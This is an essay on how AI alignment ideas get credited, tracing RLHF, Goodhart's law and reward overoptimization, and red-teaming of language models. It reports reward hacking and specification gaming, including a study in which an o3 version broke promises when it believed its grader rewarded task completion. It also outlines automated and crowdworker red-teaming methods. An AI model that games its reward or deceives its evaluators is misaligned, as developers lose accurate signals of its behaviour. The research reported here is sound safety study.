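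RLHF is probably best described as a joint product. Robotics and machine learning supplied most of the components, and people concerned with alignment did much of the work of scaling them up and applying them to language. Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF as a convergence of work on training language models with reinforcement learning and work on learning from human preferences. More broadly, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) places it at the intersection of many academic disciplines.

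This makes it harder to measure alignment's influence by counting citations of the 2017 paper. The count understates that influence when authors use RLHF without citing the paper, and overstates it when they cite the paper for the basic idea of learning a reward from comparisons, because that credits alignment researchers with something Akrour and Wilson had already published.

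## Goodhart's law and reward overoptimization

Developers can train a language model against a reward model for too long. Suppose people usually preferred the longer of two answers because it contained more information, so the reward model learned to score long answers highly. At first the language model writes fuller answers, and both its score and the quality of its answers rise. Later it begins to repeat itself and add things nobody asked about. The score keeps rising because the answers are still getting longer, but their quality falls.

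*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as a possible cause of what it calls overoptimization, and mentions that optimized models had written very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Other authors call the problem reward hacking or specification gaming, and many explain it by Goodhart's law, an older idea from economics. Credit is harder to trace than it was for RLHF because the idea has several origins and several names.

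### From monetary policy to a proverb

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." For example, a central bank might notice that spending rises and falls with some measure of the money supply, and try to control spending by restricting that kind of money. Banks and borrowers then turn to forms of credit that the measure leaves out, and the relationship breaks down.

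The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics. He argued that the more heavily officials rely on an indicator, the more reason people have to corrupt it, and the more it distorts what it was meant to monitor. Gao and colleagues trace some of the key ideas to a 1969 article by Campbell, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell arguably came before Goodhart.

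Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She wrote this in a 1997 article about audits of British universities, citing Keith Hoskin and improving his wording. According to Wikipedia's article *Goodhart's law*, Hoskin had written in a 1996 book chapter on accountability that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and called this Goodhart's law.

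Strathern's version is much broader than Goodhart's. It applies as easily to exam results or reward models as to the money supply, which is probably why AI researchers prefer it. They seldom credit her for it. Gao and colleagues begin their introduction with her sentence, in quotation marks but without a reference. They later credit the modern formulation to Hoskin and the earlier ideas to Campbell and Goodhart, but their reference list does not include Strathern. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) opens its abstract with the same sentence and calls it Goodhart's law. It gives no reference there, though abstracts rarely contain them. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) uses almost the same words and attributes them to economics.

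The entry *Goodhart's Law* in FORRT's glossary of open scholarship gives the page number of Strathern's sentence. It names Goodhart as the originator but lists none of his publications.

Strathern's case probably fails the first test for obliteration, despite the resemblance, because there is no sign that AI researchers ever regularly cited her. She also presented the sentence as a statement of Goodhart's law, so researchers who credit Goodhart are following her example.

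### Reward hacking and the four variants

The idea entered alignment research under more than one name. In 2016 Dario Amodei and five co-authors discussed "reward hacking" in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for example, might switch off its camera. The paper treated Goodhart's law as one of several causes of such behaviour.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. He set them out in a post on LessWrong in December 2017. In MIRI's *New paper* (2018), he explained that David Manheim had "helped write up my taxonomy as a paper". Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. Their four variants are:

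- Regressional Goodhart. The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for noise. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team drafts players on height alone. The players will be very tall, but not as good at basketball as their height suggests.
- Extremal Goodhart. Optimization pushes the proxy to extreme values, where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge might read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so its highest readings are a poor guide to storm damage.
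- Causal Goodhart. Somebody intervenes in a way that changes the proxy but breaks its connection with the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' marks raises the marks without teaching anyone anything.
- Adversarial Goodhart. Other people or systems, with goals of their own, exploit the proxy. The usual story, which may not be true, is that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

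These definitions are not Goodhart's. Manheim and Garrabrant state in a footnote that nobody had formally laid out the original terms and that their own categories do not match what earlier authors discussed. A LessWrong post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. If that is right, an author who writes "regressional Goodhart" owes the concept mainly to Garrabrant, even though the phrase names only Goodhart.

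### Gao and colleagues' experiment

Researchers had often noticed overoptimization before 2022, but measuring it properly would have taken a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by letting a large reward model play the part of the humans:

1. They took the reward model with six billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold reward model.
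2. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model chose the better answer in each pair. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10% for testing.
3. They trained smaller reward models on these comparisons, with between three million and three billion parameters. These were the proxies.
4. They optimized a language model's answers against one proxy at a time, and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

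They optimized with reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n sampling does not change the model.

To measure how far optimization had moved the answers from where they started, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the answers the optimized policy gives, of the logarithm that appears in the RLHF penalty, ln[π(answer) ÷ π₀(answer)]. It is zero if nothing has changed. Their distance d is its square root:

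d = √KL

For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

With 1,000 answers to choose from, KL is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9, and d is about 2.4.

Two simple curves fitted the gold score R, measured from the score of the starting policy:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The logarithm is the natural one. Roughly speaking, α determines how fast the gold score improves and β how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Both depend on the proxy and the method, so their values differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

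### Where the gold score peaks

The best-of-n curve rises with slope α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α ÷ 2β. Substituting that distance into the formula gives a peak score of α² ÷ 4β. (A caption in the paper gives α ÷ 2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) If α is 1 and β is 0.25, to take invented values, the peak is at d = 2:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score R |
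|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

A developer with this proxy should stop at about 147 answers. Picking from 22,000 would take 150 times as much compute and give a result no better than picking from six.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, with a gold score of 1.36. The score returns to zero at d = 7.39, which is 2.72 times the distance of the peak. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at only twice the distance of its own peak. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried alternatives without this fault, but they either predicted worse or needed an extra parameter.

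Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve when they had results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment with n up to 60,000, and the new scores followed the curve.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The language model's size mattered less than one might expect. A model with six billion parameters started higher than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. The RLHF penalty also did less than expected. It acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warned that other training settings might change this result.

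The formula also suggests why it helps to keep collecting comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues had found with *Pong*. If developers cover the same distance in k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the gold score is βd ln k higher than with a single round. In the example above, four rounds would add 0.5 × 2.72 × 1.39, or about 1.9. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it must fail once the rounds become short enough.

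### Why the gold score falls

Regressional Goodhart alone can't explain the decline, at least with ordinary noise. Suppose that the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and that both follow bell curves centred on zero. Then the expected gold score of an answer is

expected gold score = proxy score × Var(gold) ÷ [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1, and an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2. The proxy exaggerates, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer.

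The gold scores did fall, so either the noise was of a different kind or another mechanism caused the drop. Gao and colleagues thought the cause was mostly extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. They did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial Goodhart, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that were.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang have since shown mathematically that the effect of optimizing a proxy depends heavily on the noise. When very large errors are common enough, optimization can do harm without any other mechanism. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it makes things worse, and Strathern's sentence is compatible with both.

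The main weakness of the experiment is that it uses the gold model in place of human judges. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing from ten answers, the proxy picked "A sponge". Choosing from 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which it scored far higher than the sponge and the gold model scored far lower, as the theory predicts. But when choosing from 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Single questions are noisy, and the curves average over many of them. Still, most people would surely choose the sponge, so even the gold score is only a proxy for human judgement. The experiment measured the gap between two reward models and could not detect errors that the gold model had learned.

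Other researchers have built on the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods. It used GPT-4's judgements as the gold score, and the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic alternative. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proposed a different formula, in which performance grows roughly in proportion to

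√min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Performance improves with K until K is on the order of log M, after which only more data helps, and only slightly. Doubling the maximum performance would require quadrupling log M, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

### What the name does to the credit

Specialists can use Goodhart's name without explaining it. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026), a paper on training language models, includes a stock reasoning prompt to explain Goodhart's law, with four variations on the request, which suggests that the idea is well known. A reference would add little to such a familiar phrase, so a search for the phrase will turn up many papers that don't cite Goodhart.

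That looks like the harmless kind of obliteration that Merton described. But writers sometimes use the name for a result that Goodhart had nothing to do with, which leaves the researchers who found it without credit. They might write, for example, that by Goodhart's law the true reward eventually falls as training continues. Goodhart wrote that a relationship would collapse, not that the goal would improve, peak and then get worse. Gao and colleagues measured this later pattern in language models, and they mention that a 2020 paper by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had shown very similar curves in toy examples.

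Citations of Goodhart's own publication appear under different titles. Gao and colleagues list "Problems of monetary management", while *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) lists "Monetary relationships". Both references are to the same 1975 volume, so a count based on only one title would miss some citations of him.

The competing labels cause more trouble, because they overlap without being synonyms:

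- "Goodharting" can refer to any proxy, including an exam or a sales target.
- "Reward hacking" usually means that a system gets a high score without doing the task as its developers intended.
- "Specification gaming" is nearly the same. Anthropic uses it for a model that satisfies "the letter, but not necessarily the spirit" of its training.
- "Overoptimization" emphasizes the amount of optimization, and the point at which more of it does harm.

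Gao and colleagues treat overoptimization of a reward model as a special case of specification gaming, "also known as reward hacking", whereas *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses the phrase "overoptimization (or reward hacking)", as though the two were the same. Searching for only one of these terms therefore misses many papers about the idea, while searching for all of them retrieves papers about different things, whose authors have good reason to cite different sources.

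The word "overoptimization" isn't a reliable sign of Gao and colleagues' influence either, because Manheim and Garrabrant had already used it in the first sentence of their 2018 paper.

### Reference lists in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers differ widely in which of these works they cite. This table compares two of them with the 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues:

| Work in the reference list | Gao and colleagues (2022) | *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) | Højmark and colleagues (2026) |
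|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart, 1975 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amodei and co-authors, 2016 | No | Yes | No |
| Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | Not applicable | Yes | No |

Gao and colleagues knew of the 2016 paper, since John Schulman co-wrote both it and theirs, but they did not cite it. They cited newer work on specification gaming instead, including a 2020 post by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind. In McCain's terms, this is an indirect citation.

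In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does what it thinks its grader rewards or what its developers want. They trained copies of the same model on invented documents that made opposite claims about the grader. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training, before any safety training, broke a promise 87% of the time when the documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they claimed that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

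Strathern and Campbell are also missing from the reference list. But Højmark and colleagues needed these sources less than the table suggests, because they define reward-seeking by what a model believes about its grader, and a policy can overoptimize a proxy without believing anything. They separate their subject from older examples of specification gaming, for which they cite the 2020 DeepMind post, a 2022 paper by Joar Skalse and colleagues that defines reward hacking, and a 2016 post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about a boat-racing game. In that game, a program circled endlessly to hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. The work they cite on models that knowingly exploit their reward is all from 2024 and 2025.

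A researcher counting citations for "reward hacking" would therefore record a hidden citation here if they accepted only the 2016 paper by Amodei and his co-authors as a source, but an explicit one if they also accepted the 2020 post or the 2022 paper.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a blog post about their paper, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) define reward hacking in the background section without citing a source for the term, though they link to recent examples of the behaviour. One would expect this if the term were common knowledge, but blog posts usually have fewer references than papers.

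New vocabulary may also draw attention away from the older labels. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. It begins with the terms "training pressures" and "misaligned traits", and a search for "Goodhart" or "overoptimization" could easily miss work that uses such terms.

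### How much of this belongs to alignment research

An economist could fairly object that alignment researchers have no claim to an idea that economists and social scientists had decades earlier. Machine learning also had its own version in overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Gao and colleagues point out that this is a special case of Goodhart's law. An author who mentions the law without a reference therefore denies credit to Goodhart, or perhaps Strathern, rather than to alignment researchers.

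This objection is right about the general idea, but it doesn't cover everything now called Goodhart's law. A developer who knows only Strathern's sentence can't tell whether to pick from 100 answers or 10,000. The curves can show which is better for a given reward model. Both the curves and the definitions of the four variants came from people working on alignment.

Papers that use these more specific contributions still seem to cite them. The 2024 paper on DPO and similar methods cites earlier work on RLHF for its formula. *Extinction Risks from AI* cites Manheim and Garrabrant, as does *Embedded Agency*, which Garrabrant co-wrote. But these are all specialist papers on closely related subjects, whose authors are the most likely to give a reference. They don't show whether the much larger number of papers that mention overoptimization in passing also cite their sources.

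A better test would use a narrower phrase, such as "gold reward model," which describes Gao and colleagues' method and has no obvious use in economics or education. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses the phrase in its abstract without explanation, which suggests that specialists now treat it as ordinary vocabulary. Researchers could track what share of the phrase's mentions cite Gao and colleagues' 2022 paper, but with only four years of data, a modest decline would be hard to detect.

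## Red-teaming

Red-teaming, like Goodhart's law, is older than AI alignment research, but nobody can identify the publication that introduced it. American military planners had red teams during the Cold War, and computer security specialists took up the practice. By 2022 AI researchers were using the name for tests of language models, and its meaning had shifted as it moved between fields.

### From war games to computer networks

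*Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three games that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US Air Force. Each game was about an imaginary crisis in Europe later in the 1960s. In the first, a RED team played the Soviet Union, a BLUE team played the United States and Norway, and a CONTROL team played every other country. For two afternoons the teams made plans in separate rooms and then met to reveal them, and CONTROL ruled on what would have happened. The aim was to learn how leaders make decisions in a crisis, not to find faults in a particular plan.

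Averch and Lavin did not claim to have invented the colour names, and they recommended a RAND report from the previous year for war-gaming terminology. The colours may be much older. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace them to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy.

Forty years after the RAND games, the term covered much more than playing the enemy. The Defense Science Board (2003), in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, applied it to surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates and advisers who offer independent judgement. In the board's view, an organization sets up all three to challenge its own plans. The board called the current use of the term "relatively new" but considered the activities old, and its historical examples go back to German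 studies of tank warfare between the world wars.

The board's examples included attacks on computer systems, which the US government had already rehearsed on a large scale. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) presents declassified records of a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency red team played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba. Using off-the-shelf equipment, the team broke into Defense Department networks and seriously degraded military command systems. The department set up its first joint cyber command the following year. Commercial and government customers also invited such attacks. An undated Sandia National Laboratories press release, *Keep telling yourself*, reports that the lab's red team succeeded against 35 out of 35 information systems in two years, though some of those successes were mock attacks.

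In computer security, the term "red team" now has a fairly settled meaning. *Red team*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes a group authorized to imitate an adversary's attack on an organization to improve its security. The entry cites a 2022 government glossary, which records how people use the term but did not introduce the idea.

### What was new for language models

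AI researchers were asking people to provoke chatbots before the term "red-teaming" became common in the field. In 2021, Jing Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers try to make dialogue systems produce offensive text, and released about 5,000 of the conversations. They used the term "bot-adversarial dialogue" in their paper's title.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, described that earlier work as manual red-teaming and set out to automate it. Hand-written tests are expensive, which limits how many failures people can find and how varied those failures are. Their method has three steps:

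1. A language model, the red model, writes test questions.
2. The target model answers them.
3. A classifier, a third model trained on human judgements, estimates whether each answer is offensive.

The target was a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. When the red model simply wrote half a million questions to ask someone, the classifier labeled 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive. Writing that many tests by hand would have been too expensive.

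Perez and colleagues also trained the red model with reinforcement learning, using the classifier's score as the reward. As in RLHF, they added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of all the questions contained the same word because the red model kept repeating one successful pattern. A somewhat stronger penalty produced questions about as varied and as difficult for the chatbot as those written by paid human adversaries.

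Human and automated testing found different failures. About 36% of the human adversaries' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the questions from models trained by reinforcement learning and 2.3% of those from the untrained red model. Perez and colleagues therefore recommended using automated testing alongside human testers. They also acknowledged that the classifier could mistake harmless replies for offensive ones and miss whole categories of harm.

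Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, kept the human testers and greatly increased the scale. At Anthropic, they had 324 crowdworkers try to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation, and they released all 38,961 attempts. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. RLHF uses comparisons of this kind, so the exercise both exposed failures and supplied data for correcting them.

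Ganguli and colleagues compared three sizes of model, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, and four ways of preparing them:

| Type of model | Effect of greater size on resistance to attack |
|---|---|
| Plain language model | Little change |
| Model given examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation | Little change |
| Model that writes 16 replies and keeps those a preference model rates least harmful | Little change, but the most resistant at every size |
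| Model trained with RLHF | Harder to attack as size increased |

The third type often resisted attacks by being evasive, which makes it less useful as an assistant. The second was not significantly harder to attack than the plain model, although the examples had seemed to work well in earlier tests with fixed questions. This difference is a good reason to let testers adapt to the system they are testing.

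Both the third type and the RLHF models depended on a preference model trained on crowdworkers' attacks on the second type. About 50 people made roughly 80% of all the attempts, so some of these models' resistance may have been to the habits of a small group of testers, and another group might have found other weaknesses.

### References in reports and official guidance

The name soon appeared in law and company reports. A US executive order of October 2023 mentioned red-teaming eight times, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The order defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and gave no source in the definition. In January 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a report on Microsoft's own work, introduced AI red-teaming as a central practice, also without a reference,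 though it cited three works for doubts about whether the practice is effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defined a red team as evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. It cited sources for examples of attacks and for the method's weaknesses, but not for the definition.

These omissions do not clearly look like obliteration, because there is no agreed source that the documents should have cited. Research papers that do give a reference choose different ones. *STAR* (2024) takes its definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), published one month later, traces the practice to American Cold War simulations and cites the RAND memorandum by Averch and Lavin. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026)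 cites both Perez and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum.

Where they introduce the practice, one of these three papers explicitly cites Perez and colleagues, a different one cites the RAND memorandum, and two cite the Frontier Model Forum. If a researcher counts only these citations, the strict obliteration rate is 67% with either of the first two as the source and 33% with the Forum. The history can't settle which source to use. A catchphrase must also belong almost exclusively to its source, so "red-teaming" doesn't qualify as one, regardless of these counts.

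The term also fails the first test for obliteration, which is that authors once cited the source when they used the idea. "Red teaming" was already common in other fields when AI researchers adopted it, so from the start they could use it without citing its origin. Perez and colleagues put the term in quotation marks in their introduction and gave no reference for it. Seven months later, Ganguli and colleagues cited four works beside their definition, including Perez and colleagues. AI researchers never regularly cited a single source for the term, so such citations could not have declined. An executive order that omits Perez and colleagues does not show that their paper was obliterated, because the order's drafters may have learned the term from soldiers or security engineers.

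### Searching for a narrower phrase

Wan and colleagues searched the main venues for language processing, human–computer interaction and AI for papers that mentioned red-teaming along with a framework, taxonomy or guideline. Of the 433 papers they found, only 76 (18%) were studies that red-teamed text-based language models or agents. The rest included papers on password cracking or malware and tests of AI systems that work with images. Counting all 433 would therefore inflate the number of missing references.

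A phrase such as "automated red-teaming of language models" is much closer to what Perez and colleagues contributed. Feffer and colleagues read 104 papers on red-teaming and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safety restrictions). They put 42 of these, including the one by Perez and colleagues, in a group that used AI to generate tests or find errors. If the other 41 papers in the group all cited Perez and colleagues and none of the remaining 62 did, the strict rate over all 103 papers would be 60%, which looks like severe obliteration, even though the rate among the 41 that use the idea would be zero.

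Feffer and colleagues sorted those papers by reading them, and a search would be less accurate. Without the words "language models", "automated red teaming" can also refer to cybersecurity work, where Majumdar and colleagues list "continuous automated red teaming" as a method. Authors also use several names for the AI version. Perez and colleagues often wrote "LM-based red teaming", and other authors describe similar work only as jailbreaking.

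The three specialist papers on hand still cite the 2022 work. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) lists both Perez and colleagues and Ganguli and colleagues in its references. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also lists Ganguli and colleagues, although its subject is automated testing. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which concerns manual red-teaming, classifies earlier exercises by their design and uses Ganguli and colleagues as an example in several categories. Three papers are too few to establish a citation rate, but they give a reason to doubt that specialists have already stopped citing the 2022 papers.

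### The dispute over what the word covers

Feffer and colleagues also examined six public red-teaming exercises by companies and others, including those by Perez and colleagues and by Ganguli and colleagues. The exercises differed in who did the testing, what the testers looked for and how much the organizers disclosed. Some testers were experts with months to work, some were crowdworkers with less than an hour per task, and some were language models. Feffer and colleagues concluded that red-teaming had no agreed definition. They thought the term was useful as a broad label, but warned that offering red-teaming as the answer to every AI safety worry came close to "security theater".

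Later critics agree that AI red-teaming is flawed but propose different remedies. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and that AI companies have reduced it to a hunt for flaws in finished models. They want red teams to question a project from its inception, including whether it needs AI at all. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red-teaming should become a branch of cybersecurity red-teaming and adopt its rules of engagement, realistic imitation of attackers and procedures for disclosing findings.

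The history only partly supports Majumdar and colleagues. The RAND games were indeed broader than a search for technical flaws. But the Defense Science Board presented devil's advocates as part of an "expanded notion" of red teams, so this sense of the term may have been added later. The term had no single original meaning that AI companies could have abandoned.

The definition was still loose in 2026. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use "red teaming" to cover adversarial testing, jailbreaking and related approaches. They object that researchers increasingly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce bad behaviour, and compare the rates of different systems even when the studies define success differently.

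In November 2026, Wan and colleagues reported that only five of the 76 papers they examined developed a definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others relied on earlier definitions or left the decision to an automatic evaluator. They then gave eight such evaluators the same 1,040 replies, half from each of two models. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. One evaluator put the first model's rate at 4.4% and the second's at 1.9%, while another put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, so researchers using different evaluators could have drawn opposite conclusions from the same replies about which model was safer. A human annotator found almost no difference between the models, with rates of 4.2% and 5.0%, but the annotator was one of the researchers, so these figures are a point of comparison, not the truth.

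### When the name spreads without the method

Sinha and colleagues present evidence that AI researchers borrowed the name of red-teaming without much of the security procedure. Their review covers 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cybersecurity red teams. None of the AI papers reported planning an engagement, scanning a system or analysing its vulnerabilities. The cybersecurity papers covered more of the stages, but none described an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what teams do, especially inside companies. A researcher testing a single model also has less to scan than someone attacking an entire network.

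The older practice also included arrangements for acting on the results. The Defense Science Board praised a US Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for ways an enemy might threaten the country's missile submarines. Its staff were free to criticize, and they reported to a senior official with the power to fix the problems they found. The board's examples of failure include the Japanese navy's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942, when the presiding admiral overruled the umpires if they ruled against his own side.

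The public record for AI is hard to judge by that standard. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied exposed problematic behaviour, but none led developers to withhold the model. Developers instead proposed or made changes, but often disclosed too little for outsiders to tell whether the changes worked.

A practice has been absorbed only if people carry it out, whatever they call it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, because red teams can adapt to the system they are testing. This is a reasonable minimum requirement for red-teaming. A company that runs a fixed list of prompts and publishes the result as red-teaming has adopted the term without the practice. The company's report lowers the citation rate per mention because it adds a mention, even though the company isn't using the idea.

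The method of Perez and colleagues, by contrast, seems to have spread. AI-assisted testing was the largest group in the survey by Feffer and colleagues, and 35 of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed used a language model to judge the replies. Some of this work is called jailbreaking. A search for "red-teaming" therefore probably overcounts the people who follow the security procedure and misses some who use one model to test another.

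## Influence that was never cited

Some ideas shape later work without ever being cited. People hear them in a talk, learn them on the job, or read them in a forum post, and never credit the source. These ideas fail the first test for obliteration, which is that an idea was once cited, even if they become standard.

### How much influence reaches the reference list

Michael and Barbara MacRoberts, two biologists who became critics of citation analysis, argued that most of the influences on a paper never appear in its references. For *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986), they picked 15 papers at random from the history of genetics, a subject they said they knew well. They looked for signs of earlier work in each paper and reconstructed the reference list needed to credit it. Full credit would have required at least 719 references across the 15 papers, which contained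 216, or 30%. The best paper cited 64% of its influences, and the worst had no references. Ten years later, the MacRobertses wrote that 30% was typical of the other fields they knew, including botany, zoology and psychology.

The figure depends on two readers' judgement of what counts as an influence, and 15 papers is a small sample. The design also can't distinguish obliteration from other causes of missing citations. Some of the 503 missing references may have been to famous works that authors used to cite, and others to works that nobody had ever cited.

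Garfield (1997) did not dispute the basic observation but called it an "irrelevant truism" in *Validation of Citation Analysis*, a letter to a journal. He thought the proper question was whether a paper cites most of the relevant articles that led up to it, and he pointed out that journals in fast-moving fields leave out historical influences as a matter of policy. He argued that gaps in individual papers did not invalidate an analysis of a large enough literature. Ten years earlier, Henry Small had similarly conceded that no single reference list is a complete record of influences but defended the use of references in the aggregate.

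MacRoberts (1997) replied under the same title that only one disagreement remained. By his account, Garfield thought biases in citing were random, and MacRoberts did not. This matters for rankings, which can be inaccurate if ideas that spread mostly by word of mouth lose a larger share of their references than others do.

MacRoberts had the better argument on this point, and Garfield's own writing partly supports it. Obliteration, the subject of Garfield's 1975 essay, is a bias that affects some works more than others. In his 1997 letter, Garfield also concedes that nobody could recognize Einstein's importance from the references in that year's papers alone, and he recommends adding human memory and subjective judgement.

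Their exchange also includes an example of a missing reference that does not conceal any influence. Garfield complained that the MacRobertses ignored the literature on citation analysis, including a 1987 special issue of *Scientometrics* about their own claims. MacRoberts answered that he had not known the issue existed until Garfield told him about it in 1996. In *The mismeasure of science*, MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2018) in turn complained that other researchers had largely brushed their criticisms aside.

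Evidence is broader for the opposite error, in which authors cite works that hardly influenced them. The survey that documented it drew responses from 9,380 authors in 15 fields (*How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, 2022) and covered roughly 17,000 references (Social Science Space, 2022).

### Talks and conversations

In his forum post *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gives an example of influence through a talk. Ajeya Cotra spoke at OpenAI about situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether somebody is testing it. Ngo has the impression that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, began to take the idea seriously after the talk. Ngo thinks this was one of the main reasons Sutskever moved into alignment research.

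If Ngo is right, the talk had a large effect that wouldn't appear in any reference list, because authors don't cite their reasons for changing fields. Sutskever went on to work on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Ngo thinks this research stayed within the usual concepts of machine learning. If so, the resulting paper made little use of what Cotra had talked about, and there was no particular reason to cite it. A commenter on the post adds that the paper mostly reflected the vision of another researcher, Collin Burns. All of this is recollection, though Ngo was at OpenAI while the research was under way.

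Some researchers see no need to publish. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, lists three reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave David Krueger, a professor who works on alignment, for staying away from machine learning conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and that they were too busy. The first reason matters most here because a group that shares its ideas in conversation can influence its members' work without producing anything to cite.

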